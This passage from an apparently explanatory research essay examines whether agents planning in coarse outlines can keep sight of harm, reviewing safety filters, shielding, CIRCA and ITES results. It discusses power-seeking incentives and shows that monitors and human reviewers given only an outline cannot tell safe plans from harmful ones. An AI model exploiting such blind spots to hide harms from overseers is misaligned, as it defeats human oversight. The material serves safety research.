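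This suggests that the incentive to seek power could grow as an agent becomes more skilled, even if its goals, discount factor and level of detail stay the same. An unskilled agent gains little from extra options because it often chooses badly. Real networks also make errors in unfamiliar situations, so their values could be well above or below this range.

A brief literature search found no experiment that varied how coarsely an agent represents the future and measured whether it then sought more or less power. The arguments on both sides therefore rest on theory and small calculations. Researchers have some of the tools for a direct test. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), for example, proposes a way to use an agent's text records to estimate how strongly the agent steers what happens next. A good test would also vary whether the agent expects to learn more before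 it has to choose, since the economic models suggest this largely determines how much flexibility is worth.

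## Whether a coarse plan can keep sight of harm

An agent that plans in outline can avoid only the harms that its outline records. A rule determines which features the outline keeps, and the usual rules weren't designed with harm in mind.

### Three rules for what to keep

One rule for making a plan coarser is to keep whatever affects the agent's reward, as a planner does when it merges only bisimilar states. Under this rule, the plan is guaranteed to include a distant harm only if the harm affects the reward.

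Another rule is to keep what the model can predict, as H-JEPA's upper levels did when they lost the randomly jumping dot but kept the agent's position. A similar model might keep track of pollution that builds up steadily in a river but lose track of the risk of a sudden explosion at the factory upstream. It might still keep a slowly changing warning sign of the explosion, such as a corroding valve. These are inferences from how the dot faded and have not been tested.

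A coarse representation might leave out even a harm that grows steadily. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies *unstable modes*, which are directions in which a small disturbance keeps growing unless something corrects it, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. The paper proves that in some simple systems, a JEPA can reach the lowest possible training loss while leaving out every unstable mode. The loss measures how well the model predicts the features it encodes, and the model can predict these perfectly while leaving out other features that are just as predictable.

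In a simulated version of the pole task, a basic feedback controller using such a model failed every trial. When the researchers also trained the model to infer which actions came between two descriptions, the controller succeeded every time. Planners that searched ahead and replanned succeeded in at least 90% of trials with either model, so the first model still contained some useful information about the tilt.

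Training a model to work out the actions encourages it to keep information about whatever the agent can affect within the length of a training clip. This should include many harms the agent could cause quickly, but not slower harms or hazards the agent can't affect. A third rule addresses harm directly by keeping whatever distinguishes safe situations from dangerous ones.

### Training a description to recognise danger

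*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares these approaches in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball towards a goal, and a block changes position each episode. A *safety filter* checks each planned action and brakes instead if the action looks too dangerous. An action counts as harmful if the ball hits a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows.

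The researchers built filters on three descriptions of the scene. One came from a world model trained with Toso and colleagues' method, another from the same model with extra training on labels marking actions as safe or harmful, and the third from a separate network trained on the labels alone. They set each filter to accept about 2% of harmful actions.

| Training | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
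|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and actions | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Prediction, actions and safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Safety labels alone | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The researchers grouped similar situations and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in the same cell as a harmful one. A filter that made one decision per cell would have to refuse at least that share to stop every harmful action in the data. The filters in the last three columns can make finer distinctions, so they refuse fewer safe actions.

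The first description left out the block, although the camera images showed it. The block never moved during an episode, so it was perfectly predictable, but the ball's actions couldn't move it, which is probably why training did little to preserve it. The description trained on safety labels alone kept the block, and it used only 20 numbers where the others used 192. A very compact description can therefore preserve information about danger if researchers train it to.

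These results come from one maze and one world model, and the labels cover only the moments just after an action. A harm that takes a year to appear would not be labeled until a year after the action. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm, which impact penalties were meant to avoid.

### When a coarse reading of "safe" is wrong

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) works out when a safety guarantee for a coarse description also holds for the real system. In the worst case, a model can perfectly predict everything it records and still rate the real situation as safe while it becomes increasingly dangerous. This can happen when a quantity that leaves no trace in the description keeps growing and makes the system less safe without limit.

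A monitor that receives only the description and the agent's actions cannot detect harm that the description omits, because a safe run and a disastrous one look identical to it. In one example, the description recorded the movement of a pole but not the position of its cart. Two runs produced the same record, but the cart left one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 9 seconds in the other.

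If the hidden part can do only limited damage, a guarantee is still possible:

true safety ≥ coarse reading − largest hidden drop in safety

For instance, if the coarse reading is 0.5 and hidden features can lower safety by at most 0.4, true safety is at least 0.1. This bound requires the reading to be calibrated so that it never overstates the safety of a chosen reference state.

The researchers then trained 60 small networks to describe the cart and pole, and gave half of them the extra task of making the cart's position recoverable. They estimated that 29 of those 30 left some room for a guarantee, compared with none of the 29 other networks that kept the cart on its track. This difference didn't show up in prediction error, which was slightly higher on average for the networks with the extra task. A developer who judged world models only by their predictions could easily choose one that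 leaves no room for a guarantee.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, found related failures in a physical robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. With both an ordinary and a thermal camera, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials, but with the ordinary camera alone it failed in 85% of them. When the researchers trained the model to predict thermal images, the robot lifted the pan every time without a thermal camera, though often earlier than necessary.

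In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues made the robot more cautious, aiming to prevent all but about 12% of spills. It then spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle, but refused to pour from an empty bottle 82% of the time. A robot with a touch sensor spilled equally often but refused only 40% of the harmless pours. Caution can make up for missing information, but it makes the agent less useful because the agent refuses more harmless actions.

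### Leaving out detail only where safety still holds

A planner can also add detail until it can rule out failure. *Dynamic Abstraction Planning* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) presents such a planner for CIRCA, a system for controlling machines that must react in time to prevent disasters. In its example, a robot arm packs parts into a box and has to press a button within 30 seconds of an emergency light coming on.

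The planner can start with just two states, light off and light on. The system can reach failure from "light on", so the planner looks for an action that prevents it. Pressing the button takes at most two seconds but requires an empty gripper, and the coarse state doesn't record what the gripper holds. The planner therefore splits "light on" into two states, one with the gripper empty and one with it full. If the gripper is empty, the arm presses the button. If it is full, the planner must find another response or make sure the arm never gets into that state. The planner doesn't split "light off", because what the gripper holds makes no difference to safety there.

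The method is safe because it counts a threat that could occur in even one of the situations a coarse state covers, but counts an action as protection only if the arm can perform it in all of them. Averaging over those situations could make a serious threat look small.

In one of the largest test problems, the planner needed 89 states instead of 826 and took about 1 second instead of 222. The comparison is only approximate because the prototype didn't yet check timing in full. The guarantee covers only the events and failures that designers have described. Goldman explains in *Abstraction for Real-time Intelligent Control* that CIRCA also simplifies time by summarising how long events take.

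### Bounds instead of averages

Wolfe, in *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, applies a similar idea to long courses of action. The method is called *angelic semantics*, and Wolfe introduced it with Bhaskara Marthi and Stuart Russell in 2007. It gives each high-level action two descriptions:

- The optimistic description covers every state the agent might be able to reach by carrying out the action in some way, with a cost that no way of doing it can beat.
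- The pessimistic description covers only states the agent can certainly reach, with a cost it never has to exceed.

The agent can commit to a plan before working out the details if the plan reaches the goal even on the pessimistic description, and it can discard a plan that misses the goal even on the optimistic one. Only the remaining plans need more detail. "Angelic" refers to the assumption that the agent will choose whichever way of carrying out the action suits it best.

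Suppose the coffee robot can take a shortcut through the server room, for a gain of 10, or take the corridor, for a gain of 6. Its outline merges ten equally likely versions of the server room. In nine, the robot can cross without doing damage, but in the tenth, it drips water on a server whichever route it takes, for a loss of 50. The corridor always leads to a loss of between 2 and 4, averaging 3.

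| Route | Worst case | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server room | −40 | 5 | 10 |
| Corridor | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A planner that compares averages sends the robot through the server room, while one that compares pessimistic bounds sends it down the corridor. The second planner still has a reason to examine the server room more closely, because the room's best case is better than the corridor's. If the robot finds that the room is one of the nine harmless versions, it can take the shortcut safely.

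Pessimistic bounds become less useful as the outline gets coarser, because a very coarse state nearly always includes some disaster. With the 96% overlap in the maze experiment, for example, a filter that made one decision per cell would refuse almost every safe action. The angelic assumption is wrong when chance or other people determine the result. If the robot can't control whether the lift will work, it shouldn't plan as though it could choose, so CIRCA's stricter rule is more suitable.

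### Adding detail where the stakes are high

An agent can also use bounds to see where more detail would be worth the effort. Suppose a closer look at the server room takes effort worth 1 unit. A cautious robot that doesn't look takes the corridor and gets 3 on average. If it looks first, it gets 10 from the shortcut nine times out of ten and 3 from the corridor otherwise, which averages 9.3, or 8.3 after subtracting the effort.

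If the shortcut's worst result were a wet carpet, a loss of 2, the shortcut would still be worth at least 8. That is more than the corridor's best case, so a closer look could not change the decision.

Irreversible harm deserves particular attention because the agent can't correct it later. In the 3Doors problem, running into a closed door causes permanent damage. One example model from Baum and colleagues records damage in every state, but each door only in states within two steps of it. A long-range planner could likewise track a few irreversible harms throughout its outline and leave most other details until later, though it would still have to recognise which harms are irreversible.

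### When the harm comes into view too late

Filling in detail as events approach helps only if the agent discovers the harm while it can still prevent it. In the original server-room example, the robot drips water during steps 0 to 9 and the server fails at step 40. If the robot adds detail ten steps ahead, it discovers the failure at step 30, more than 20 steps after the last drip. Replanning can then prevent the failure only if the robot can dry the floor in time.

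An agent needs detail before its last chance to prevent a harm, which may come long before the harm occurs. This is a serious weakness of coarse plans, because a commitment can look minor when the plan omits its consequences. Part of the solution may be to record whether the agent can still return to a known safe state, which it can often check without predicting every possible disaster.

*Model predictive shielding* uses this idea. Before each action, the system simulates taking it and then switching to a *backup policy*, such as braking. If the backup would still bring the agent to safety, the system takes the action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop, so the backup has to take over while at least that much space remains.

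Braking can also leave the agent stuck in front of an obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a short-range planner that looks for a safe way round and considers only states from which the backup would still work. Across 13 test problems, the new shield intervened 76% less often than the standard one, and the agent earned 29% more reward.

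Later work extends shielding to cases that rely on learned estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model and allows a small chance of backup failure at each step. The total chance of failure is at most the sum of these chances, so keeping that sum to 1% over 10,000 steps requires an average of one in a million per step. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of the backup's future costs. The agent may exceed its safety budget by γ/(1−γ) times the error in that estimate, or 99 times the error when γ = 0.99.

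Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) found in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that even short predictions could be enough to identify the best path through a grid world while keeping strict safety guarantees. But *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes filters that miss dangers in unfamiliar situations because their world models are too optimistic there.

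Shielding also needs a backup that works. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that these methods need a representation of which states are safe. Stopping a robot prevents a collision, but closing a factory doesn't remove the pollution already in the river. For slow harms, the backup may have to be a clean-up or repair, which is harder to simulate and may not exist.

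### Safety checks on subgoals and on the steps between them

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, a method that checks safety at two levels of planning. The upper level chooses subgoals about ten steps ahead. Training steers it towards subgoals that a learned model rates as safe, and away from those with a high expected cost over the rest of the episode. The expected cost is needed because a subgoal can be safe in itself but lie behind an obstacle. The lower level learns to reach each subgoal safely by simulating its next few steps in a world model.

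The tests used a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes and a robot arm that pushes an object. There is a cost of 1 for each step the four-legged robot spends too close to a wall or the pushed object spends in a danger zone.

| Task | Cost limit | Average cost with ITES | Success with ITES | Best success without a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 15.2 | 88% | 38% |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 183 | 35% | 5% |
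| Pushing an object | 25 | 12.8 | 42% | 5% |

Some of the other methods had low costs in the mazes mainly because the robot hardly moved. Meeting the cost limit also doesn't always mean avoiding danger. Episodes in the W-shaped maze last at most 500 steps, so a limit of 200 lets the robot spend two-fifths of a full episode too close to a wall. In the C-shaped maze, the standard deviation of the cost was 17.3, more than the average cost.

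Safe subgoals alone weren't enough. When Gorbov and colleagues removed the lower-level check, safety costs varied more because the robot could pass through danger on its way to a safe subgoal. A version without subgoals was also less safe. It could look only ten steps ahead because the world model's predictions became unreliable over longer periods.

For a harm 40 steps away, ITES has to rely on the upper level's estimate of future costs, which it learns from costs it has already incurred. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulated maze but not for an irreversible harm in the real world, where even one occurrence may be too many.

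### Whether people can review an outline

A shorter plan should be easier for people to check. The original CIRCA planner listed 54 fully specified situations in which the arm should press the emergency button, and the newer one covered them with three coarse descriptions. Someone supervising the coffee robot could check a dozen errands but not thousands of motor commands. Shorter plans would also help overseers who give approval rewards.

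A reviewer who sees only a plan's outline has the same limitation as an automatic monitor. If a safe plan and a harmful one have identical outlines, even an expert cannot tell them apart. The proof by Mootz and colleagues concerns automatic monitors, but the same reasoning applies to people. The ITES results suggest that an outline can also mislead when every subgoal it lists is safe but the robot enters danger between them.

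Learned outlines such as H-JEPA's are even harder to review. Zhang and colleagues turned its lists of numbers back into pictures, but details that fade at higher levels are also fainter or missing in the pictures. A reviewer who hadn't seen the original image might not realise anything was missing.

Reviewers catch more harms with an outline than with a full plan only if the outline shows enough of them. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of the harms an outline shows, but only 60% of those in a full plan because they get tired. If the outline shows half of all harms, they catch 45% of the total, which is less than with the full plan. If it shows 80%, they catch 72%, which is more.

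No study seems to have measured these rates for AI plans. Goldman and colleagues measured how large their plans were and how long they took to produce, but not how well people could check them. Researchers could plant harms in a set of plans and give some reviewers the full plan, some an outline, and some an outline that also states the worst case for each step. Reviewers in the last group could ask for more detail wherever the worst case looked serious.
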